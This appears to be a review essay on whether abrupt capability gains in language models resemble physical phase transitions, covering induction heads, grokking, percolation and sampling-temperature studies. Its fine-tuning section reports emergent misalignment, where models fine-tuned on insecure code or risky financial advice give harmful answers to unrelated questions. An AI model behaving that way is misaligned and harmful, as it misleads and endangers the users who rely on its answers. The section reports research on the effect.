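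Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this advantage grew from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) to about 0.4 in models with two or more layers, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a small bump there. The models also began to make the mistakes that induction heads should cause. For example, they became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had already mentioned Mrs Dursley twice. Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change and suggest it may be analogous to melting ice.

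The researchers tested the link between induction heads and in-context learning in two ways. One-layer models never acquired much in-context learning, as expected if the ability needs heads in two different layers. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token, one-layer models acquired the ability and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also removed induction heads from small trained models, and those made only of attention layers lost almost all in-context learning. They had no removal experiments for their largest models and only 15 checkpoints of each. They acknowledge that these models may have learned to combine layers in general when in-context learning appeared, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms at once.

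Later experiments partly fill this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in models that were predicting synthetic sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight or nine previous-token heads from three models with about a billion active parameters, and their accuracy at copying a pattern fell to almost zero. This is weaker evidence, because accuracy was only 1 to 5 per cent to begin with and, in one model, removing random heads also eliminated most of it.

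Induction heads probably do not account for all in-context learning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (*The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, 2025) found other heads that copy whole words or concepts and are responsible for tasks such as translating a word. Without the ordinary induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise copy exactly.

The internal change also takes more than one step. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. After 1 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but could not yet copy a repeated sequence. It could copy one by the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens. In the older OLMo-1, the head was in place by 8 billion tokens, and copying passed the researchers' threshold by 12 billion.

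Copying does not require the usual induction pattern either. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) penalised that pattern throughout training, and some models still learned to copy by reading the same information from neighbouring positions.

### Syntax in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, went further in manipulating a structure during training. They studied BERT, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. The researchers measured this specialisation by using the attention weights to guess which word each word depends on and counting how often the guess was right.

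The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, and the attention measure spiked at the start of the drop. Soon afterwards, accuracy began to rise on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical one of two nearly identical sentences. The abrupt changes remained with continuous metrics.

They then retrained BERT with an extra loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. The results after 100,000 steps are averages over three seeds.

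| Treatment of the structure | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The structure clearly helps BERT learn grammar, but BERT can learn a good deal without it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. On BLiMP, where chance is 0.50, the suppressed models kept 17 of the 24 points that ordinary models gain above chance. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with the models' abilities. The penalty itself may also do damage, since it discourages heads from using the words that matter most for grammar.

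Their most suggestive result for the comparison with physics is that a network's behaviour depended on its training history. After brief suppression, the spike came earlier and was larger. After longer suppression, it never came, even once the researchers had removed the penalty and were training the network on the same data and loss as an ordinary one. This looks like hysteresis, but slow training could produce the same pattern, and nobody has checked whether the two kinds of network would eventually converge.

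Chen and colleagues use "phase transition" interchangeably with "breakthrough", and locate the transition at the point where a curve's slope increases most. Almost any smooth curve that bends upwards has such a point, so finding one doesn't show whether there is a singularity.

### The waves behind grokking

In grokking, the internal change comes well before the jump. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. They then worked out how the finished network does it. It represents each number as a position on a circle, using the sine and cosine of 2πka/113 for a few whole numbers k. Standard trigonometric identities turn addition into rotation, and each candidate answer c gets a score proportional to

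cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is highest when c is correct. With a single wave, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. The network adds five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score 1.4.

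Deleting any of the five waves from the network's output greatly increased the loss, while deleting everything else reduced it by 70 per cent, so the waves are not a by-product of some other method. Nanda and colleagues then used them to track earlier stages of training. The "restricted loss" keeps only the five waves and measures how well the new method works by itself. The "excluded loss" removes the waves and tests the network on its training examples, so it rises as the network relies less on memorisation.

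The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 epochs. The waves then grew steadily until epoch 9,400, while training and test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remains of the memorised solution. These networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

This is the best evidence here of emergence in the physical sense. Five waves account for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores, a far simpler description than a list of its weights. But the new organisation formed gradually, so its appearance did not coincide with the jump in accuracy. The measures also require knowledge of the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when a network would grok.

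A gradual change during one training run doesn't rule out a phase transition as the amount of data varies. Bi and colleagues tested for such a transition with their measure of a few dominant directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes related work by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, who explain grokking as competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. Their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses the general solution after further training on fewer examples. Ungrokking is easier to compare with a phase transition than a jump at some training step is, because the amount of data can serve as a control parameter.

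### Stages without a known circuit

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient, the measure of effective complexity in Watanabe's formula, without knowing what a network will learn. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked it in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve levelled off, then looked for changes within each stage.

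| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases, and the future induction circuit's heads began to connect |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning appeared |

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in a fifth stage. The match in the first four stages suggests that the coefficient reflects real development, and training runs with other seeds gave similar stages. But the researchers did not intervene on the coefficient or the circuits, and left the causal question to future work.

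The third stage is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian transition because the coefficient fell. If the later solution also has the lower loss, it has the lower free energy at every large number of examples, so adding more examples never changes which solution is favoured. Hoogland and colleagues note that existing theories do not explain such stages.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that abilities developed in a particular order in much larger models, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2. Both could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested, after 21 and 42 billion tokens respectively. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the smaller model learned not to supply a label where none had recurred. By 630 billion tokens, the larger model could retrieve a label by its category, which the smaller model never learned to do. With five or six checkpoints per model,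 the results show the order of these changes more clearly than how abrupt they were.

### Transplanting attention patterns

The strongest recent test takes a structure from later in training and puts it into the model at an earlier point. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with many checkpoints saved during training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size, on simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. For each run, they recorded the checkpoint at which the correct token first became the most likely one. The ability appeared at very different times in different runs, though earlier on average in larger models, and some small models never acquired it.

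The researchers then recorded the attention patterns of up to 16 heads just after the jump and imposed them on the same network at the checkpoint just before it. With its weights unchanged, the earlier network recovered most of the later one's performance. The rest of the network could therefore already use these patterns, but its heads did not yet attend to the right places.

The size of the effect is partly due to the researchers choosing the heads that most improved the answer on the same prompt. Most checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, so a jump between two of them could have been gradual over that interval. Baherwani and colleagues caution that the tasks are simple and the result may not hold for larger models.

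The researchers examined the mechanism more closely in a task with 16 input bits, where each output bit depends on three of the inputs. The loss fell in steps, one for each output bit the network learned. In one step, two of the network's eight attention heads found the right inputs together. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct inputs from the start, the plateaus between steps disappeared. The delay therefore comes from searching for the right inputs, and the calculation that follows is easy to learn.

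### How much of the network changes

The formation of one circuit is a local change, whereas boiling reorganises the whole body of water. The two-state system in the first section switches more sharply at larger N because all N units change state together. If only three heads changed in a model of any size, adding more heads elsewhere would not make the switch sharper. A local change can still affect behaviour broadly, as the formation of induction heads does, but it is not by itself the kind of collective change that becomes a singularity as the system grows.

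Most of these studies show local change. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that movement along only three directions in weight space accounts for the appearance of an induction head in a simplified transformer. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) found that in models of about a billion active parameters, three to six heads formed a strong induction circuit within roughly the first 2 per cent of training. How local the change looks depends on how strongly a head must show the induction pattern to be counted. In Pythia 1B, 33 to 43 of the 128 heads showed more of the pattern than chance would explain. It also depends on model size, since the 16 heads that Baherwani and colleagues transplanted make up about 4 per cent of the heads in their largest model but two-thirds of those in their smallest.

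Xu also found that only about a third of the heads in either the early or the final induction circuit were in both. In two of the three models, some of the strongest early heads lost the pattern while other heads acquired it. The ability to copy therefore outlasted some of the heads that first produced it. This favours a coarse-grained description, because one can say that the network continues repeated patterns without listing the heads that do so.

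The most widespread change that Xu reports involves attention sinks, heads that put much of their weight on the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads classed as sinks rose from 7 to 70 per cent between two neighbouring checkpoints. The checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart, at 117 and 264 billion, so the change may have been gradual. The classification also applies a threshold to a continuous measure. In the other two models, the share rose gradually over many checkpoints. None of Xu's six main findings links the sinks to a gain in ability, and in OLMo they spread long after the induction circuit had formed.

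Wang also looks for a network-wide change by measuring how far disturbances spread among the gradients, the signals that adjust the weights. The largest cascade of disturbances grows as N^D, where N is the number of parameters, and D rose continuously from about 0.90 before learning to 1.20 afterwards. The main networks had at most 2,001 parameters and learned a logical rule with only four possible inputs. All four were in the training set, so the experiment cannot distinguish memorising from generalising.

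Scores and internal organisation can also change separately. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that Pythia 1B's internal features for grammar kept developing after its accuracy levelled off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) traced jumps in OLMo-2 1B's accuracy to the last phase of training, when developers lower the learning rate and switch to selected data. Accuracy rose from 2 to 37 per cent on addition and from 38 to 98 per cent on questions about colours. The same components became more consistently important across the colour questions, but less so on another task. According to the study, the jumps probably occurred because the new data resembled the tests, which requires no spontaneous reorganisation.

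### Percolation

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, propose a way for many small pieces of knowledge to produce a global change. They trained transformers on an invented language with a simple grammar, 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided among ten classes. An entity's class determines which properties it can have, so a man can walk but a telephone cannot. Most of the training was on producing valid sentences, and the rest was on unscrambling sentences and building them from given words.

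The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. After about 10,000 steps, it began to match entities with descriptions they had never been paired with in training. Unscrambling improved shortly after each of the last two changes.

To explain the last change, Lubana and colleagues draw a graph with a dot for every entity and every property, and a line wherever the training text pairs the two. Suppose the text has a walking man, a tall man and a walking lawyer. The lawyer is connected to "tall" through "walking" and "man", and the researchers assume the model can infer the missing pair, "tall" and "lawyer". With few lines, the graph consists of small separate clusters. Once there are enough lines, one cluster spreads across much of the graph, a change called percolation.

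A short calculation gives the threshold. If there are E entities and K properties, and each possible line is present with probability p, an entity has about pK properties, and each of those leads to about pE further entities. Two steps along the graph therefore multiply the number of entities reached by p²EK. The cluster keeps growing if this exceeds 1, so the threshold is

p = 1/√(EK)

This corresponds to √(EK) lines. One class in the main experiment has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so about 402 of its 162,000 possible pairs are enough.

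If new pairs appear in training at a steady rate, the time to reach the threshold should grow with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should double it. Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties and divided the training time by the square root of that number. The onsets then lined up on two measures of whether the model matched entities with valid descriptions. Square-root growth is distinctive because merely seeing every property once would take time at least proportional to their number. For unscrambling, however, the onset time grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties would delay it eightfold. They do not explain this exponent.

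The theory is less accurate about where the threshold lies. The researchers estimate that a fast-memorising model could have learned about 15 per cent of the pairs before it began to generalise, some 60 times the share at which the theory predicts the large cluster will form. The model may need training on each pair many times, or following links may be only part of what it has to learn.

Ordinary percolation is a continuous transition, so even complete agreement with it would not make the change resemble boiling. In a very large graph whose dots are equal numbers of entities and properties, with an average of c lines per dot, the share S of dots in the largest cluster satisfies S = 1 − exp(−cS).

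| Average lines per dot, c | Dots in the largest cluster | Pairs it connects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 2 per cent | 0.04 per cent |
| 1.10 | 18 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 1.50 | 58 per cent | 34 per cent |
| 2.00 | 80 per cent | 63 per cent |

The cluster grows from zero without a jump, so Lubana and colleagues call the transition second-order, although their definition of emergence requires a "discontinuous improvement" in performance.

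Percolation does have a proper infinite-size limit, in which the numbers of entities and properties go to infinity. Physicists can treat the average number of clusters as its free energy, but that free energy describes the graph of training data, not the network's weights. The researchers' intervention also changed the data, and their evidence for the large cluster comes from the model's outputs. A more direct test would check whether the internal representations of a class merge at the predicted threshold, and whether preventing the merger stops the model from generalising.

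## Transitions in a trained model's output as temperature or fine-tuning varies

Sampling temperature is a cleaner control parameter than model size or training time. It is a single number that sets how randomly a trained model chooses each token, and changing it does not alter the weights. The user can generate as much text as they like at any fixed temperature, so the length of the text can serve as the system size.

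For each possible next token i, a language model computes a score z_i, called a logit. Sampling at temperature T picks token i with probability

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A language model samples each token from a Boltzmann distribution in which token i has energy −z_i, where z_i is the token's logit. At temperature T = 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned in training. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1, and as T grows, the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary become closer to equal.

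### One token at a time

Sampling at temperature T raises each learned probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If p(x) is the learned probability of a whole text x with n tokens, sampling it token by token gives it the probability

p(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ Z₂ … Z_n)

Here Z_t is the rescaling factor at position t, which depends on the text before that position. A Boltzmann distribution over whole texts would instead divide by the same Z for every text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two methods differ.

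Suppose that a text has two tokens, and that the first is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. Only one token can follow A, but ten equally likely tokens can follow B, so each text that starts with B has probability 0.06. A temperature of T = 1/2 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. If it is applied to each token separately, A and B have weights 0.16 and 0.36, so the text starts with A 31 per cent of the time. If it is applied to whole texts, the single A text has weight 0.16 and the ten B texts have a combined weight of 0.036, so the text starts with A 82 per cent of the time.

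If a longer text repeats this choice independently, the divergence between the two distributions grows in proportion to the number of repetitions. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) proved that the same linear growth can occur with two other common sampling methods, which discard unlikely tokens at each step.

A Boltzmann distribution over whole texts has a free energy, −ln Z, but token-by-token sampling has no single Z from which to calculate one. As a result, its heat capacity can be negative, meaning that average energy rises as temperature falls, which cannot happen in equilibrium. If a text's energy is −ln p(x), cooling the two-token example from T = 1 to T = 1/2 lowers the average energy from 2.05 to 1.26 when sampling whole texts, but raises it to 2.23 when sampling token by token. A phase transition is still possible, because some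 long-run average could become non-analytic as texts get longer, but the equilibrium formulas are no longer a reliable way to interpret a peak or a slope.

### A critical point in generated text

Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, make the most detailed case for a phase transition in a trained model's output. They used the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, which repeats phrases endlessly at low temperatures and produces nonsense at high ones. They generated 10,000 texts for most combinations of temperature and length, labelled each word with its part of speech, and measured how the correlation between proper nouns changed with the distance between them. At T = 0.4, the correlation levelled off above zero, so even distant parts of a text were related. At T = 1, it fell as the distance to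 the power −0.2, and at T = 1.6 it fell faster.

Their main evidence is how the correlations depend on length. If m is the share of words in a text that are proper nouns, they calculate

τ = N × (variance of m across texts)

where N is the number of words. This is the counterpart of a magnet's susceptibility. Below a temperature of about 1, τ grew in proportion to N, and above it τ levelled off. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters behaved similarly, as did small models trained on five other languages. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that the model has a critical point near T = 1, which would make the transition continuous. They also mention that two stable states may coexist near that temperature, which would suit a first-order transition better.

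The growth of τ may come from repetition. Suppose half the texts get stuck repeating a phrase in which 30 per cent of the words are proper nouns, and the other half repeat a phrase with none. Then m is 0.3 or 0 however long the texts are, and τ is 0.0225N. The texts have real long-range order for as long as the loops last, but if a loop typically breaks after 10,000 words, τ will level off in texts much longer than that. If the loop lifetime rises smoothly as the temperature falls, shorter texts would show a crossover that looks like a transition.

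With a fixed model, τ must eventually level off. A transformer predicts each token from a limited number of preceding tokens, its context window, which has a finite number of possible contents. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next. The standard theory of Markov chains then implies that long-run averages are analytic in the temperature and that correlations eventually decay exponentially. As in Ising's chain of spins, infinite length alone does not produce a singularity, and the context window would have to grow as well.

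Nakaishi and colleagues argue that natural language is itself critical, partly because the model predicts real text best near T = 1. But training optimises the model's predictions at T = 1, so the best temperature would be close to 1 whether or not a transition occurred there.

Sun and Haghighat (2025), in *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, place the transition at a temperature of about 1.2. They defined an energy from the similarity between the vectors that represent the tokens in a text, and measured it in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The energy curve bends at about the same temperature in all of them, which they interpret as a second-order transition. But every text had 1,024 tokens, so the data can't be used to test whether the bend sharpens as texts get longer. They also claim that models with at least 7 billion parameters gain the ability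 to recognise their own nonsense. Their evidence is indirect: at temperatures above the transition, the energy stays high in these models but falls again in smaller ones.

### Power laws without a critical temperature

Power-law correlations are a familiar sign of a critical point, but they can have other causes. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) studies an artificial language in which one symbol produces two, each of those produces two more, and after ten rounds the 1,024 symbols at the bottom of the tree form the text. Because the grammar is known, Kühn and Rosenow could calculate the exact probability of each next token without training a network, then sample at different temperatures.

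The information that the last token carries about an earlier one fell as a power of the distance between them at every temperature tested. The exponent changed smoothly with temperature, with no plateau at low temperatures and no clear exponential decay at high ones. The high-temperature results are less certain because the signal became indistinguishable from noise so quickly that some fits used as few as three levels of the tree.

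The shape of the tree explains the power law. In a simplified version, each symbol is a spin that tends to match its parent, and every step along the tree multiplies the correlation by a factor q below 1. Doubling the distance between two tokens adds only two steps to the path between them, one up and one down. Each doubling therefore multiplies the correlation by q², which produces a power law at any temperature.

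The tree can also nearly reproduce the growth of τ. The number of tokens at a given distance doubles when the distance doubles, so the sum of the correlations keeps growing if 2q² is above 1 and levels off if it is below 1. When q is 0.98, doubling the length of the text multiplies the sum by about 1.92, compared with 2 for a true plateau in the correlations. The sum's divergence is a kind of singularity, but it doesn't lead to an ordered phase, because the tokens in this tree never settle into a lasting common alignment. Distinguishing the tree's behavior from a true plateau in a trained model would take a wide range of text lengths.

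Kühn and Rosenow do not rule out a transition in trained models, because their grammar has a fixed structure and no obvious counterpart to the endless repetition that Pythia produces at low temperatures.

A different artificial grammar does appear to have a transition, and the grammar is simple enough for researchers to run the full set of finite-size tests. In *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (Toji, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026), a text starts from a single symbol and grows as symbols split into copies of themselves. Between splits, symbols switch among 20 types, and at low temperatures they are more likely to make switches that match their neighbours. The temperature is a parameter of this switching rule, not the sampling temperature of a trained model.

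Toji and colleagues generated texts of 16 to 4,096 symbols. Their order parameter was a magnetisation, which measures how far one type of symbol dominates. In longer texts, the magnetisation changed more sharply near a temperature of 0.24, and the susceptibility was larger. After rescaling, the susceptibility curves for different lengths coincided. A chain with only short-range interactions normally has no phase transition, but symbols far apart in the finished text may have been neighbours when it was shorter.

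They identify the change as a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, an unusual continuous transition in which correlations follow a power law at every temperature below the critical one. The evidence that a transition occurs is stronger than the evidence that it is of this type. Their rescaling formula assumes that the correlation length grows as a power of the distance from the critical temperature, as it does at an ordinary continuous transition. At a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, the correlation length grows exponentially. Their Binder parameter also dips below zero, which can happen at a first-order transition.

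### Searching without an order parameter

Nakaishi and colleagues had to decide to count proper nouns, and a different choice might have missed the change. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, avoid this choice by comparing everything the model writes. At each value of a control parameter, they:

1. Generate texts at several settings just below that value and several just above it.
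2. Use the model's own probabilities to calculate how likely each text is to have come from either side.
3. Turn the results into a score that is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly distinguishable.

A peak in the score marks a rapid change. For prompts asking a chat version of Mistral 7B whether a number was larger than 42, the score peaked at 42, as it should for a model that can compare numbers. For Pythia models given only a number, the score peaked between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia encodes 2020 as one token and 2021 as two. The method can find abrupt changes that nobody thought to look for, but it does not identify their cause.

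Arnold and colleagues also varied the temperature of the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters. For one prompt, the score peaked at about 0.02, where the output stopped being almost deterministic, and at about 0.5, where it became disordered. They say the second change is probably better described as a crossover, because it also appears in a model that picks words by overall frequency and ignores context. They also found a negative heat capacity at low temperatures and attribute it to sampling one token at a time.

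"Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models" uses "phase transition" for any sudden shift in qualitative behaviour. Its outputs were only ten tokens long, so the results show abrupt changes but not what happens as output length approaches infinity, the limit in which physics defines a phase transition. Generating longer texts would not be enough to fix this. Even if tokens were independent, a longer text would contain more evidence about the temperature that produced it, so the paper's score for how much the output distribution changes with temperature would rise without any transition.

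### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A model fine-tuned on narrow but harmful data, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues reported that this effect coincides with a sharp turn in the direction of the weights that fine-tuning adds.

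Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the harmful behaviour but not its link to a sharp turn in the weights. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. The weights turned sharply at about step 200 of the first round, but the turn did not match the rise in harmful answers and did not recur in later rounds.

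Rao and colleagues found that an apparent case of hysteresis, a lasting effect of the model's history, came from a difference in length between the datasets. About 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the harmful behaviour, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again.

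Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models by direct preference optimisation at 13 values of β, a control parameter that an experimenter can hold fixed. This method trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and β sets how the training balances those preferences against staying close to the original model. Qwen-1.5 changed smoothly, and LLaMA-2 never gained a positive logic score. Mistral's logic score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012, and slightly negative at 0.009.

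The narrow band of β values where the logic score is positive may be noise. The score averages three questions, and its positive values ranged from 0.04 to 0.16. At β = 0.006, the standard deviation across five seeds was about 0.13. Pollanen reports that the sign of the score could change with the seed near the edges of the band.

Pollanen also tested for hysteresis in Mistral. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had an average logic score of 0.29. Models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12. The second group trained for twice as long, so the difference could come from the extra training instead of hysteresis. A third group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have separated the two explanations. Pollanen says the physics terms are used to organise the results, not to make a claim about thermodynamics.

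| Study | Control parameter | Sizes compared | Kind of change | Ability gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakaishi and colleagues | Sampling temperature | Text lengths | Continuous, by their account | None |
| Sun and Haghighat | Sampling temperature | Model sizes, at one text length | Continuous, by their account | Recognising nonsense, inferred from energy |
| Kühn and Rosenow | Sampling temperature | Distances within a text | Smooth | None |
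| Toji and colleagues | Temperature of a grammar rule | Text lengths | Continuous, of an unusual type | None |
| Arnold and colleagues | Sampling temperature | None, for the temperature result | Abrupt, with one probable crossover | None |
| Rao and colleagues | Order and amount of fine-tuning data | None | Abrupt | None; the model's behaviour changes |
| Pollanen | β | None | Abrupt in one model of three | Small, unstable gain in logic |

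### Temperature and learning

Lowering the temperature from 1.6 to 1 can turn a model's output from nonsense into readable text, and would probably raise its score on almost any test. But the model has learned nothing, because its weights haven't changed. Even proof that the output undergoes a phase transition as temperature varies would therefore not show that a model undergoes one when it learns an ability.

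Nakaishi and colleagues come closest to connecting transitions in temperature with changes during training. They repeated their measurements on partly trained versions of Pythia and found that, at T = 0.6, τ began to grow with text length at around step 128 of 143,000. This indicates when long-range order appears in the model's output, but it does not make that appearance a phase transition, because the number of training steps is not a control parameter and the limit they consider is that of increasing text length.
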